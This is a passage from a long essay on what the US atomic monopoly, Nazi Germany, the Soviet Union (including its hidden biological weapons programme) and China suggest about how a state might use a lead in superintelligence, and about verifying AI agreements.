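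A more generous American offer would probably have failed too. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. This is one man's recollection, but it fits what both governments were doing.

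### Russell's case for threatening war

If Stalin refused international control, America could try to force him to accept it while only America had the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, became the most famous advocate of this course. He believed that only a world government with a monopoly of force could prevent an atomic war, and that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle to one.

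Bertrand Russell has often been accused of wanting to bomb Moscow at once. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) collects his statements and finds that he usually proposed an ultimatum, which he expected the Soviets to accept. In a private letter of September 1945, he said he "should not dream of advocating" an unprovoked American war for world empire. But in October he argued in the magazine *Cavalcade* that war would be justified if Russia refused to join a world confederation after time for reflection. He wrote that an excuse for war "would not be difficult to find" (quoted in Blitz, *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*).

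In December 1947 Bertrand Russell wanted a Western alliance to tell Russia to join or face war, and he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". But the following May, Russell (1948) wrote to a correspondent, Walter Marseille, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." He thought the war would still be worth fighting, even though he expected the Soviet army to reach the English Channel, the first atomic bombs to fall on occupied Western Europe, and most of the region's educated people to die in Soviet labour camps.

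Blitz defends the policy as a threat meant to prevent war, which fairly describes Russell's public statements up to 1947. But making such a threat commits a country to fight if it fails. Russell accepted this, saying in a 1959 BBC interview that nobody could threaten without being "prepared to have your bluff called". His case therefore depended on a guess about how Stalin would respond, and the evidence suggests that he guessed wrong. Stalin was already spending heavily on a bomb although his country was in ruins, and he blockaded Berlin while America had 50 bombs and he had none.

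Albert Einstein wanted world government as much as Russell did, but without an ultimatum. He proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, setting up the organisation without it while leaving membership open to it.

### Why Truman's government did not act

Some officials in Washington held views similar to Russell's. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988/89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that such thinking was surprisingly widespread. His article mostly covers 1949 to 1954, and he found that American leaders grew more cautious when they felt militarily weak and bolder once they had rearmed.

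Preventive war never became policy, though. Harmon and colleagues summarised TROJAN as a plan for a war that Soviet aggression had forced on the United States. Perkins, citing a book on the Pentagon's secret plans, describes it as a scheme for a surprise attack, but the Joint Chiefs' own papers do not support that description.

America had strong military reasons for holding back. In 1946 it had nine bombs, too few to cripple a country that had survived the German invasion. By 1949 it had many more, but its officers thought that even a perfectly executed attack would leave the Soviet army free to invade Western Europe. In April 1950 NSC 68, a secret policy review for Truman, rejected preventive war mainly on the grounds that the Kremlin would not surrender and could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. NSC 68 also said that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans.

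Overestimating how long the monopoly would last may also have encouraged restraint. The consultants of 1946 expected it to fade in five to twenty years. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. Russell wrote in his letter that professional strategists had told him the West would be stronger in a few years and Russia would still have no bomb, so it made sense to wait. But people who correctly expected a short monopoly did not necessarily want to attack. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, predicted a lead of only three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They concluded that the country needed an international agreement.

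Moral and public limits are harder to measure. In July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs. Lilienthal, by then head of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded him saying that the bomb was no ordinary weapon because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. In September 1950 Truman told Americans on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, not of free democracies. By then the Soviets had bombs too, which made this easier to say. Truman had also bombed two cities, and his officers had plans to bomb seventy. He seems to have had more scruples about starting a war than about using the bomb in one.

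Later events help a little in choosing between these explanations. By 1953 America had 1,169 bombs and the Soviet Union had about 120, according to estimates in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. America still did not attack, so the shortage of bombs cannot be the whole explanation. But the Soviet army could still overrun Western Europe, and Soviet bombs could now destroy its cities. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no American president facing the real prospect of nuclear war believed dominance was achievable or safe. Because attacking looked dangerous throughout, we cannot tell from the record whether conscience alone would have stopped Truman.

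### Whether the lead produced the nonproliferation regime

The main rules against the spread of nuclear weapons came after the years when America's lead was greatest. America made one serious attempt at such rules during its monopoly, the Baruch Plan, and it failed. This history does not support Aschenbrenner's hope that an America with a clear lead in AI could get China to accept rules on the spread of dangerous weapons.

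Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, nineteen years after the monopoly ended. The American stockpile had peaked at 31,255 warheads the year before, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet Union already had more than 6,000 in 1965, and Britain, France and China had also built bombs. The treaty let those five countries keep their weapons, and the other members promised not to acquire any. Moscow and Washington drafted much of it together and submitted identical texts in August 1967. The Soviets had their own strong interest in keeping nuclear weapons out of West German hands.

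American power also helped because America's promise to defend West Germany and Japan reduced their need for their own bombs. Russell had proposed a similar arrangement in his *Cavalcade* article as a less ambitious alternative to world government. He suggested that America keep its monopoly for the time being and protect any country that agreed not to build atomic weapons. But such guarantees work on allies, who want protection. To restrain other countries, America needed the cooperation of the Soviet Union, which it had failed to restrain. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for two leading AI powers making rules for the rest of the world than for one of them dictating terms to the other.

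### What carries over to superintelligence

The monopoly was far from a decisive advantage. America could destroy Soviet cities but could not disarm or occupy the Soviet Union, or protect Western Europe from it. Superintelligence would remove those limits if it did what Aschenbrenner expects. A government that could disable an enemy's army and missiles with few losses of its own would lack Truman's practical reasons for restraint, and only moral and political reasons would remain. Because Truman had practical reasons as well, American restraint from 1945 to 1949 is weak evidence that a democracy with superintelligence would restrain itself, and so a poor standard for judging an autocracy.

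The dispute over who should disarm first would probably return with AI. A country that is ahead will want inspections before it slows down, and its rival will want it to stop first. The dispute is easier to settle before either side has superintelligence, while neither has much to give up.

The idea of controlling a bottleneck applies only partly to AI. Advanced chips resemble uranium because few companies make them and training the best models takes many of them. But someone who steals a bomb has only that bomb, while someone who copies a trained model can run it on any suitable chips they already have. An authority that controlled the supply of new chips would still have to worry about the chips already in use and the models already trained.

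Stalin's spies had told him about the American project years earlier, but he began his crash programme only in the weeks after Hiroshima. Beijing's lack of visible interest in a race to superintelligence might end just as suddenly if an American system did something equally shocking.

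## Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union

Truman led a democracy, so we need other cases to judge what a dictator would do with a military lead. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both had armies that their smaller neighbours could not resist for long. Hitler used his army almost at once and started a war that destroyed his regime. Soviet leaders dominated the countries on their western border for more than forty years, but they usually backed down from confrontations with countries that could do them serious harm.

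### How Germany got ahead

The Treaty of Versailles had limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks or aircraft. After taking power in 1933, Hitler rearmed, secretly at first and openly from 1935. In 1936 he put Hermann Göring in charge of a Four Year Plan to prepare the country for war. By 1938 Germany was spending about a sixth of its national income on its armed forces, roughly twice the British share.

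Germany therefore had a head start over countries that had begun rearming later, but Britain and France had large empires to draw on and could catch up. Britain built almost as many military aircraft as Germany in 1939, and at least a third more in 1940. Germany was also running short of materials. Wright and Stafford, in *A Blueprint for World War?*, explain that by autumn 1937 a steel shortage had put rearmament well behind target, and that the frustrated heads of the armed services pressed for a meeting with Hitler.

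### The meeting of November 1937

The heads of Germany's armed services got their meeting with Hitler on 5 November 1937, and he spent most of it on foreign policy. His adjutant, Hossbach, wrote up the minutes five days later. According to *Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* (Hossbach, 1937), Hitler asked his listeners to treat what he said as his last will and testament if he died.

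Hitler's argument started from food. There were more than 85 million Germans, he said, and they could not feed themselves from their own soil. Imports were unsafe because Britain controlled the sea routes. The only remedy was more farmland in Europe, and since all of it already belonged to somebody, Germany would have to take it by force. It would have to do so by 1943 to 1945 at the latest, for these reasons:

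1. Germany's modern weapons would become obsolete, and it could not keep its "special weapons" secret for ever.
2. Other countries were rearming and would erode Germany's relative strength.
3. The army would run out of fresh reserves.
4. Any bad year could bring a food crisis, and Germany lacked the foreign currency to buy its way out.
5. The Nazi movement and its leaders were getting older.

"One thing was certain, that we could wait no longer," the minutes read. Hitler would move sooner, perhaps in 1938, if civil strife or a war with Italy tied down the French army. He would attack Austria and Czechoslovakia first. He reckoned that seizing them would supply enough men for about 12 new divisions and, if Germany drove out 3 million of the inhabitants, food for 5 or 6 million people.

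The war minister, Werner von Blomberg, and the head of the army, Werner von Fritsch, objected. Hossbach recorded their repeated warnings that Germany must not end up fighting Britain and France. They argued that even while fighting Italy, France could put a stronger army on Germany's western border than Germany could, and that the Czechs had fortifications like France's Maginot Line. The foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, doubted that a war between Italy and the Western powers was close. Hitler replied that he was convinced Britain would stay out. Within three months all three men had lost their posts, Blomberg and Fritsch through personal scandals (the accusation against Fritsch was false), and Hitler had taken direct command of the armed forces. By then Germany was fully a personalist dictatorship.

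Historians disagree about how seriously to take the minutes. A.J.P. Taylor argued in 1961 that Hitler was mainly manoeuvring against conservatives who wanted to slow rearmament. Many of the details turned out wrong, since France had no civil war and did not go to war with Italy until 1940. But Hitler repeated the same worries about time before he attacked Poland, so the minutes are good evidence of how he thought about his lead, though a poor guide to his plans.

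### Czechoslovakia, Poland and the attack on the Soviet Union

Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 without a fight. At Munich that September, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the Czech border region that contained most of the fortifications Blomberg had worried about. German troops occupied Prague the following March. Czech-built tanks later equipped three of the ten armoured divisions that invaded France. Each easy success made the next attack more feasible and Hitler more confident that nobody would stop him.

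Britain and France then promised to defend Poland. In *The Fuehrer's speech, to the Commanders in Chief on 22 August 1939* (Hitler, 1939), Hitler said that he had decided in the spring on a conflict with Poland, although he had earlier meant to turn against the West first. He again argued for acting soon, because the economy could hold out for only a few more years, Germany's favourable circumstances would be gone in two or three, and nobody knew how long he would live. The next day his foreign minister signed a pact with Stalin, which removed the danger of a war on two fronts. Hitler still hoped that Britain would stay out, but it declared war on 3 September 1939, more than three years before the start of the period he had named in 1937.

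In June 1941, with Britain undefeated, Germany attacked the Soviet Union. Stalin had killed or imprisoned many of his best officers but was now rebuilding his army, so Germany's advantage would probably shrink if it waited. Hitler also argued that Britain would lose its last hope once Russia fell. But he badly overestimated Germany's advantage. In August the chief of the army general staff, Franz Halder, wrote in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.

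### Ideology and the closing window

Fear of losing the lead explains the timing of Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union better than his motive. In 1941 the Soviet Union was selling Germany grain and oil, while Britain was at war with it. Hitler had written in the 1920s that Germany should take land from Russia, and after the victories in France he reportedly told a general that his hands were finally free for the "showdown with Bolshevism". His planners expected tens of millions of Soviet civilians to starve so that Germans could eat, which no calculation about relative strength required.

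The supposed need for land was ideological. After 1945 West Germany had less territory and millions of refugees, yet it grew rich through trade within about fifteen years. Hitler had considered trade and rejected it, partly because Britain could cut it off in wartime, but that was a real danger only if he intended to fight Britain or its allies. Other countries were rearming largely because they expected him to attack, as he admitted in 1937, yet he used their rearmament as a reason to hurry.

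Some governments have let a military advantage lapse without going to war. When German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, France had the stronger army and could see that its advantage was disappearing, but it did not use force. The United States later let its nuclear monopoly expire. The German case therefore supports a fairly specific fear, that a ruler who already wants conquest will use a temporary lead before it disappears. That fear would apply to a lead in AI that lasted only a few months.

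### Where Soviet leaders used force

Stalin and Hitler divided the weak countries of Eastern Europe between them in a 1939 pact. Under it, Stalin took eastern Poland, the three Baltic states and part of Romania, and attacked Finland. By the end of the war in 1945 his army occupied most of the region, and by 1948 communists loyal to Moscow governed Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia.

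Stalin's successors sent in troops when they feared losing an Eastern European satellite state. In October 1956 Hungarians rose against their communist government. Soviet leaders decided on 30 October to negotiate and pull out, then reversed themselves the next day. Nikita Khrushchev argued that the West would take a retreat as weakness. The US government had already told Soviet leaders that it did not see Hungary as a potential ally. The invasion killed about 2,500 Hungarians, and some 200,000 fled. In August 1968 hundreds of thousands of Soviet and allied soldiers occupied Czechoslovakia to end the reforms of Alexander Dubček, who had not proposed leaving the Soviet alliance. The Czechoslovak army had orders not to resist.

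Afghanistan also had a communist government, but it was failing. In March 1979 Soviet leaders refused its request for troops. In December they sent troops, killed the president, Hafizullah Amin, whom they suspected of turning towards America, and installed a replacement. They expected a short operation, but the war lasted nine years and killed nearly 15,000 Soviets and perhaps a million Afghans.

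### Where they held back

In 1946 Stalin kept troops in northern Iran past the withdrawal date he had agreed to. He withdrew them that spring after American protests, a debate in the UN Security Council and an Iranian promise of oil rights, which Iran's parliament later refused to honour. When Yugoslavia's communists defied him in 1948, Stalin threatened them for years but never invaded. Yugoslavia had a large army of former partisans and soon had American aid.

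In 1955 Soviet troops left eastern Austria in return for a promise of neutrality. Nobody forced them out, although American, British and French troops left the rest of the country at the same time. In 1962 Khrushchev removed his nuclear missiles from Cuba when the alternative was probably war with a country that had several times as many warheads. In return, America promised not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Putting Soviet missiles in Cuba had been a reckless gamble, though, so the crisis is an example of Soviet caution only after America resisted.

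In December 1981 the independent trade union Solidarity was threatening communist rule in Poland. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the Politburo that the Soviet Union should not send troops even if Solidarity came to power, because Western sanctions would be a heavy burden. The Soviet army was already stuck in Afghanistan. Three days later the Polish general Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law, so Andropov's stated position was never tested.

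The American diplomat George Kennan had predicted much of this pattern from Moscow. He wrote in the *Long Telegram* (1946) that Soviet power did not take unnecessary risks, "unlike that of Hitlerite Germany", and usually withdrew when it met strong resistance. In an article the next year, he added that a single defeat would not discourage Soviet power for long.

The Soviet quarrel with China offers a closer comparison with Hitler. After their soldiers clashed on the border in 1969, Soviet officials began asking foreigners how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that in April 1970 two senior Soviet figures told Americans that Moscow would eventually have to destroy the Chinese arsenal, even if that meant using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was far stronger, and its advantage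 was shrinking as China built more bombs. Yet it did not attack while it had that advantage. China could have answered with a long war along their 4,300-kilometre border, where Zilinskas notes that about 2 million Chinese had gathered in 1966 to support their country's claims.

Soviet leaders expanded mainly where they expected weak resistance and held back where they expected a damaging response. The main exception came in 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev had more than half a million soldiers in Eastern Europe and let its communist governments fall without using them. No enemy was threatening to retaliate. He needed Western money and goodwill, but he had also come to think that holding these countries by force was wrong and not worth it. Since the Soviet Union was still a one-party state, his choice is evidence against the idea that an authoritarian government with overwhelming local force always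 uses it, though that choice depended heavily on who happened to be in charge.

### Whether Soviet motives were defensive

If Soviet leaders dominated their neighbours out of fear, they might have relaxed their control once nobody could attack them, but if they wanted to expand and only fear held them back, the same invulnerability would have been a disaster for everyone else.

Geoffrey Roberts, in *Stalin's Wars* (2006), argues that Stalin wanted friendly governments on his border as protection against a revived Germany, and hoped to go on working with Britain and America. Germany had invaded Russia twice in thirty years, and the second invasion killed about 27 million Soviet citizens. John Lewis Gaddis, in *We Now Know* (1997), thinks a cold war was unavoidable as long as Stalin was in power, because Stalin sought security by taking it away from others. Vojtech Mastny, in *The Cold War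 and Soviet Insecurity* (1996), accepts that Stalin was afraid but calls his craving for security insatiable.

The evidence is mixed on whether Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982, would have shown restraint. He reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that communists should "string along with the capitalists for a while", build up their forces and return to a more aggressive policy by the mid-1980s. He may have said this to reassure hardliners who disliked his agreements with America. But Zilinskas quotes a senior general's account that Brezhnev trembled in exercises when he had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

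I find Mastny's view of Stalin the most convincing. It is worrying because a ruler could remain suspicious of foreigners even if a superintelligence protected him from their armies.

### The secret biological weapons programme

Soviet leaders were also willing to break a treaty outright when they thought nobody would notice. In November 1969 President Nixon announced the end of America's offensive biological weapons programme, and Britain proposed a worldwide ban. Britain's draft treaty would have prohibited research on such weapons and allowed on-site inspections. America and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The Soviet Union, America and Britain became its depositaries, which keep the official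 text and receive other countries' ratifications. When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons, according to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland.

The Soviet Union had been making biological weapons since before the Second World War. At the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme. The newest part was Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria that resisted antibiotics and to combine different viruses.

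The whole Soviet biological weapons programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, by Leitenberg's count. Its staff numbered 60,000 according to Biopreparat's former deputy chief, as reported in GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), and roughly 65,000 according to Tucker and Vogel (2000). Biopreparat alone employed about 40,000 of them, by the estimate in the Arms Control Association's *Building a Forward Line of Defense*. Seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents, but its stockpiled weapons still used older strains that had not been genetically modified.

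Most of these people did not officially know what they were working on. Each institute had a public story about civilian research, a second story for trusted staff about defence against germ attacks, and a true purpose. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, only 30 of the 4,200 employees had clearance to know the true purpose (CISSM), though some of the others must have guessed it.

Moscow's reasons for taking the risk are still unclear. The KGB told scientists that America had secretly kept its own programme going. American intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding the Soviets false reports through a double agent until 1971. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say the deception may have reinforced Soviet suspicions, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises their book. But Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former officials that it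 did not affect the decision. Ambition at home also played a part. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for modern biology, and colleagues remembered him saying that the party would refuse to pay for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon. The remark may be apocryphal.

### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They put up posters warning against uninspected meat and burned shipments at roadblocks, while the KGB confiscated hospital records. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the army did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, though doctors might have saved more lives if they had known.

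The story remained credible abroad for years. According to documents from the National Security Archive, Matthew Meselson, an American biologist who reviewed the intelligence for his government, doubted that a leak was to blame. In 1988 two Soviet doctors toured the United States and described 96 cases and 64 deaths, attributing all the deaths to bad meat. Meselson and several other experts found the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

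After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that a military biology laboratory had leaked anthrax spores into the air. They interviewed families, read gravestones and studied pathologists' notes. Starting from an official list of 68 dead, they removed three people whose tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added an unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths. They also traced 11 survivors. Nearly all the victims had spent their days in a strip about 4 kilometres long that began at the laboratory. Sheep and cattle died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown steadily in that direction on 2 April, and on hardly any other day that month.

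### The lie and the admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme when he defected to Britain in October 1989; no inspector or satellite had done so. The following January the Soviet foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) shows from internal memos that the ministry backed down after the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything Moscow had said before. After America and Britain protested in May 1990, officials drafted a reply stating "We have no biological weapons" for the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to give in August.

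Gorbachev denied the programme as well. By Leitenberg's count, American and British leaders and officials pressed him or Shevardnadze about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, so his assurances were not sincere, though his own officials also lied to him about the details. Even a sincere promise from a foreign leader may be worth little if his generals can hide a weapons programme from him.

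In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of independent Russia, who had been party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak, ordered an end to the programme. In May he reportedly said that the KGB had admitted military work caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. That September the deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, admitted that banned activities had continued from 1946 until March 1992, according to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*. Russia also agreed to visits with "unrestricted access", samples and interviews, in a statement that FAS reproduces. But its negotiators dragged out the talks on military sites, which ended in 1996. In 2014 the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and nobody abroad could say whether the work had stopped.

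### Treaties that the other side could check

Brezhnev's government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles a month later. It largely kept the missile limits, which American satellites could check by counting Soviet silos. But it violated the biological convention, and no outsider could see how much bacteria was being grown inside a vaccine factory.

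Moscow cheated on one of the 1972 nuclear agreements, the treaty limiting missile defences. The treaty required large early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country and face outwards, but the Soviet Union built one deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites found it in 1983, before it was working. Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, admitted the violation in 1989, and the Soviet Union tore the radar down. Cheating on the biological weapons ban continued for about 17 years after the ban took effect.

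The nuclear treaties of Gorbachev's time relied on inspectors as well as satellites. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and America 846. American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it. The START treaty of 1991 required cuts in long-range missiles and bombers from 2,100 to 1,600, and GAO reported in 2003 that Russia was eliminating them as required, with American help. The Soviet Union complied less fully with the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Its commanders tried to exempt three army divisions by calling them naval infantry, but the other members noticed and Moscow had to make up the difference.

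Gorbachev's government destroyed missiles under inspection while secretly developing new germ weapons. The same leader and generals kept one promise and broke the other, so their general honesty cannot explain the difference. The chance of getting caught explains much more of it. Russia's later conduct also fits this explanation. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and in 2014 America accused Russia of having tested a banned missile, which Russia denied.

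Inspection deserves only part of the credit, because a government is more willing to accept inspectors when it already means to comply. Gorbachev wanted fewer missiles, which were expensive. Missiles are also easier to check than biological weapons because, as GAO points out, equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. The first British and American visitors to Biopreparat, in January 1991, left more suspicious than they had arrived, but without proof. Negotiators spent six years drafting inspection rules for the biological convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

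An agreement on AI would have to deal with both kinds of problem. Large data centres are easy to spot, as Patel told Aschenbrenner, but what their chips are computing is hard to detect, as was what was growing in the vats, because the same hardware can train a medical model or a weapon. Negotiators could limit the size and number of data centres with some confidence that Russia or China would comply. Verifying a ban on particular uses would require people inside the data centres, and probably a few defectors.

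## China's conduct abroad since 1949

China is the authoritarian state that most supporters of racing to superintelligence have in mind. Between 1949, when Mao Zedong's communists took power, and 1980, it fought the United States, India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam. It has become far stronger since then and has not fought another war. But it has seized reefs that its neighbours claim, broken its promises to Hong Kong and rehearsed a blockade of Taiwan.

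### Territorial disputes

States go to war over territory more often than over any other issue, so territorial disputes are a natural place to look for signs of aggression. *Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel 2008) counts 23 territorial disputes involving China between 1949 and 2005. China offered concessions in 17 of them and used force 16 times, across six disputes. The 16 uses of force exclude small clashes between border guards unless China captured land.

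| Dispute | When China used force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1950–54, 1954, 1955, 1958, 1995–96 | Unsettled |
| Indian border | 1959–61, 1962, 1967, 1986 | Unsettled |
| Soviet border (eastern part) | 1969 | Agreement in 1991 |
| Vietnamese land border | 1980, 1981, 1984 | Treaty in 1999 |
| Paracel Islands | 1974 | China holds them all; Vietnam still claims them |
| Spratly Islands | 1988, 1994 | Unsettled |

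China later made concessions to Moscow and Hanoi, so those two borders count towards both totals. Fravel found in an earlier study that when China settled a dispute, it usually accepted less than half of the contested land. For example, it had claimed about 28,000 square kilometres from Tajikistan and settled for about 1,000.

China compromised in border disputes in exchange for an end to its neighbours' help for rebels in its border regions, where Tibetans, Uyghurs and other minorities live. It signed border agreements with six neighbours between 1960 and 1963, after a revolt in Tibet and a famine. It compromised in eight more disputes in the 1990s, after the Tiananmen protests and during separatist violence in Xinjiang. A government with superintelligence might be able to crush any revolt without help, and would then have less reason to make such bargains.

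Fravel argues that China tended to attack when it thought its bargaining power in a territorial dispute was declining. That power depends on how much of the disputed land a state holds and how well its forces can reach the rest. Between 1970 and 1973, the Philippines and South Vietnam occupied eleven features in the Spratlys, where China held nothing, and South Vietnam sold oil rights to Western companies. In January 1974, China fought South Vietnam for two days and took the Paracel Islands it did not already hold. The Paracels were the only disputed islands in the South China Sea that its navy could then reach.

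China's conduct toward Taiwan fits the same pattern. In September 1954 China began shelling Jinmen, a Taiwanese-held island just off the mainland, hoping to prevent a defence treaty between Taiwan and America, which the two signed that December. In 1996 it fired missiles near Taiwan's two main ports as the island was becoming democratic and support for formal independence was growing. Similar tensions in 1962, 1999 and 2002 passed without violence after American officials told Beijing that they did not support what Taiwan's leaders were doing.

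This is the logic of preventive war, and it suggests that China might be more dangerous if it were losing an AI race than if it were winning. The theory does not explain every case. Fravel accepts that China attacked Vietnamese hilltops in the 1980s to put pressure on Vietnam and its Soviet ally, and that nobody knows exactly why it occupied Mischief Reef in 1994. He also relies heavily on Chinese memoirs and official histories, several of which describe the attacks as "counterattacks in self-defence". These sources probably make China's leaders look more reactive than they were.

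Fravel estimates that China has seized less than 3% of the land it has contested. The figure would be much larger if China had been able to take Taiwan, which makes up about 15% of the total. Fravel's study excludes China's bloodiest war, in Korea, and its 1979 invasion of Vietnam, because neither was mainly about a border.

### Tibet and Korea, 1950

Tibet had governed itself since shortly after the fall of the Chinese empire in 1912, although no major power recognised it as independent. In October 1950 Chinese troops defeated its small army in about two weeks. Beijing regards this as the recovery of Chinese territory rather than a foreign war.

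In the same month, China entered the Korean War. Mao had approved North Korea's plan to invade the South, and when the invasion failed, American-led forces advanced towards the Chinese border. Mao wanted to keep those forces away from the border and to save a communist ally. Several of his senior colleagues thought the war too dangerous, since China had no atomic bombs and America had hundreds.

After his first victories, Mao expanded his aims and decided to drive the Americans out of Korea altogether. His troops captured Seoul in January 1951 but soon lost it, and the armistice of July 1953 left the front close to where the war had started. China's official count is about 197,000 dead, and many foreign estimates are much higher.

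### India in 1962, the Soviet Union in 1969 and Vietnam in 1979

China and India both claimed Aksai Chin, a high desert in the Himalayas, and China had built a road through it. By late 1961 Indian intelligence believed that China had used military posts to take control of another 4,600 square kilometres there. India responded by setting up 36 posts of its own, some of them behind Chinese positions. According to a Chinese diplomat whom Fravel quotes, Mao expected an attack on India to "create ten years of stability on the border".

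China attacked India on 20 October 1962 and routed its army. About 1,400 Indian and 700 Chinese soldiers died. After a month, China declared a ceasefire and withdrew from the large area it had overrun in the east, but kept Aksai Chin. Countries rarely give back land they have conquered, but the Chinese army would have struggled to supply its troops across the mountains in winter, and America had begun sending India weapons.

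On 2 March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. The Soviet Union had doubled its infantry divisions in the region, and its invasion of Czechoslovakia the previous August had alarmed Beijing. The Chinese wanted to show that they would not give way. A larger battle followed two weeks later. After the Soviet Union hinted that it might strike China's nuclear sites, the two governments agreed to talks that autumn. China got the island in the 1991 settlement. Attacking a much stronger nuclear power was a serious gamble, so weakness did not always make Chinese leaders cautious.

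The war with Vietnam was less about land. Vietnam signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in November 1978 and invaded Cambodia the next month, overthrowing the Khmer Rouge, whom China supported. Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader after Mao, said that Vietnam needed to be taught a lesson. More than 200,000 Chinese soldiers crossed the border on 17 February 1979, captured several towns and left by 16 March. Estimates of Chinese deaths range from about 7,000 to more than 25,000. The invasion failed in its most obvious aim, since Vietnam kept its army in Cambodia for another ten years, but it showed that the Soviet Union would not fight to protect its ally.

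### Smaller clashes since 1979

China has fought no large war since it left Vietnam. In the same period, America invaded Panama, Afghanistan and Iraq, and Russia invaded Georgia and Ukraine. Chinese forces have killed people in smaller clashes, including 64 Vietnamese in a fight over Johnson Reef in the Spratlys in March 1988. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley in the Himalayas, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese died.

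So far, greater strength has not led China to fight more at sea. Zhang (2019) found that China used military coercion in the South China Sea in the 1990s, no coercion from 2000 to 2006, and mostly non-military coercion after 2007, although its navy had improved greatly by then. In its dispute with Japan over the Senkaku Islands, China kept a low profile until 2010. According to *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands* (Fravel, 2016), it then became more assertive after Japan detained a Chinese fishing boat and later bought three of the islands from their private owner.

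Some of Fravel's optimism proved wrong. In 2008 he considered the Indian border and the Spratlys "effectively neutralized" as sources of conflict. China then began building seven artificial islands in the Spratlys in 2013, and the killings in the Galwan valley were the worst on the Indian border in more than 50 years. China had already settled the disputes it cared least about, and by 2020 Fravel thought there was less room for compromise in the remaining ones, as he wrote in *Mike Pompeo criticized China for not respecting its neighbors' territorial integrity*.

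### Promises to Tibet and Hong Kong

In May 1951 Tibet's representatives, under heavy pressure, signed an agreement to accept Chinese rule. In return, Beijing promised to leave Tibet's political system and the Dalai Lama's powers unchanged. Beijing dissolved the Tibetan government after the 1959 revolt.

Hong Kong's experience was similar, though slower and much less violent. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, China promised the territory a high degree of autonomy, its own courts, and freedom of speech and assembly for 50 years after Britain left in 1997. It mostly kept this promise for two decades. After huge protests in 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020 without a vote in the territory's legislature. The next year, it cut the legislature's directly elected seats from half the total to 20 out of 90. In 2024 a court jailed 45 opposition politicians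 and activists.

Britain considers China to be in continuing breach of the Sino-British Joint Declaration on Hong Kong. Beijing replies that national security was always its responsibility and that Britain has had no say since 1997. China also had less to lose by breaking the promise in 2020, when Hong Kong's economy was about 2% of the size of the mainland's, down from nearly a fifth in 1997.

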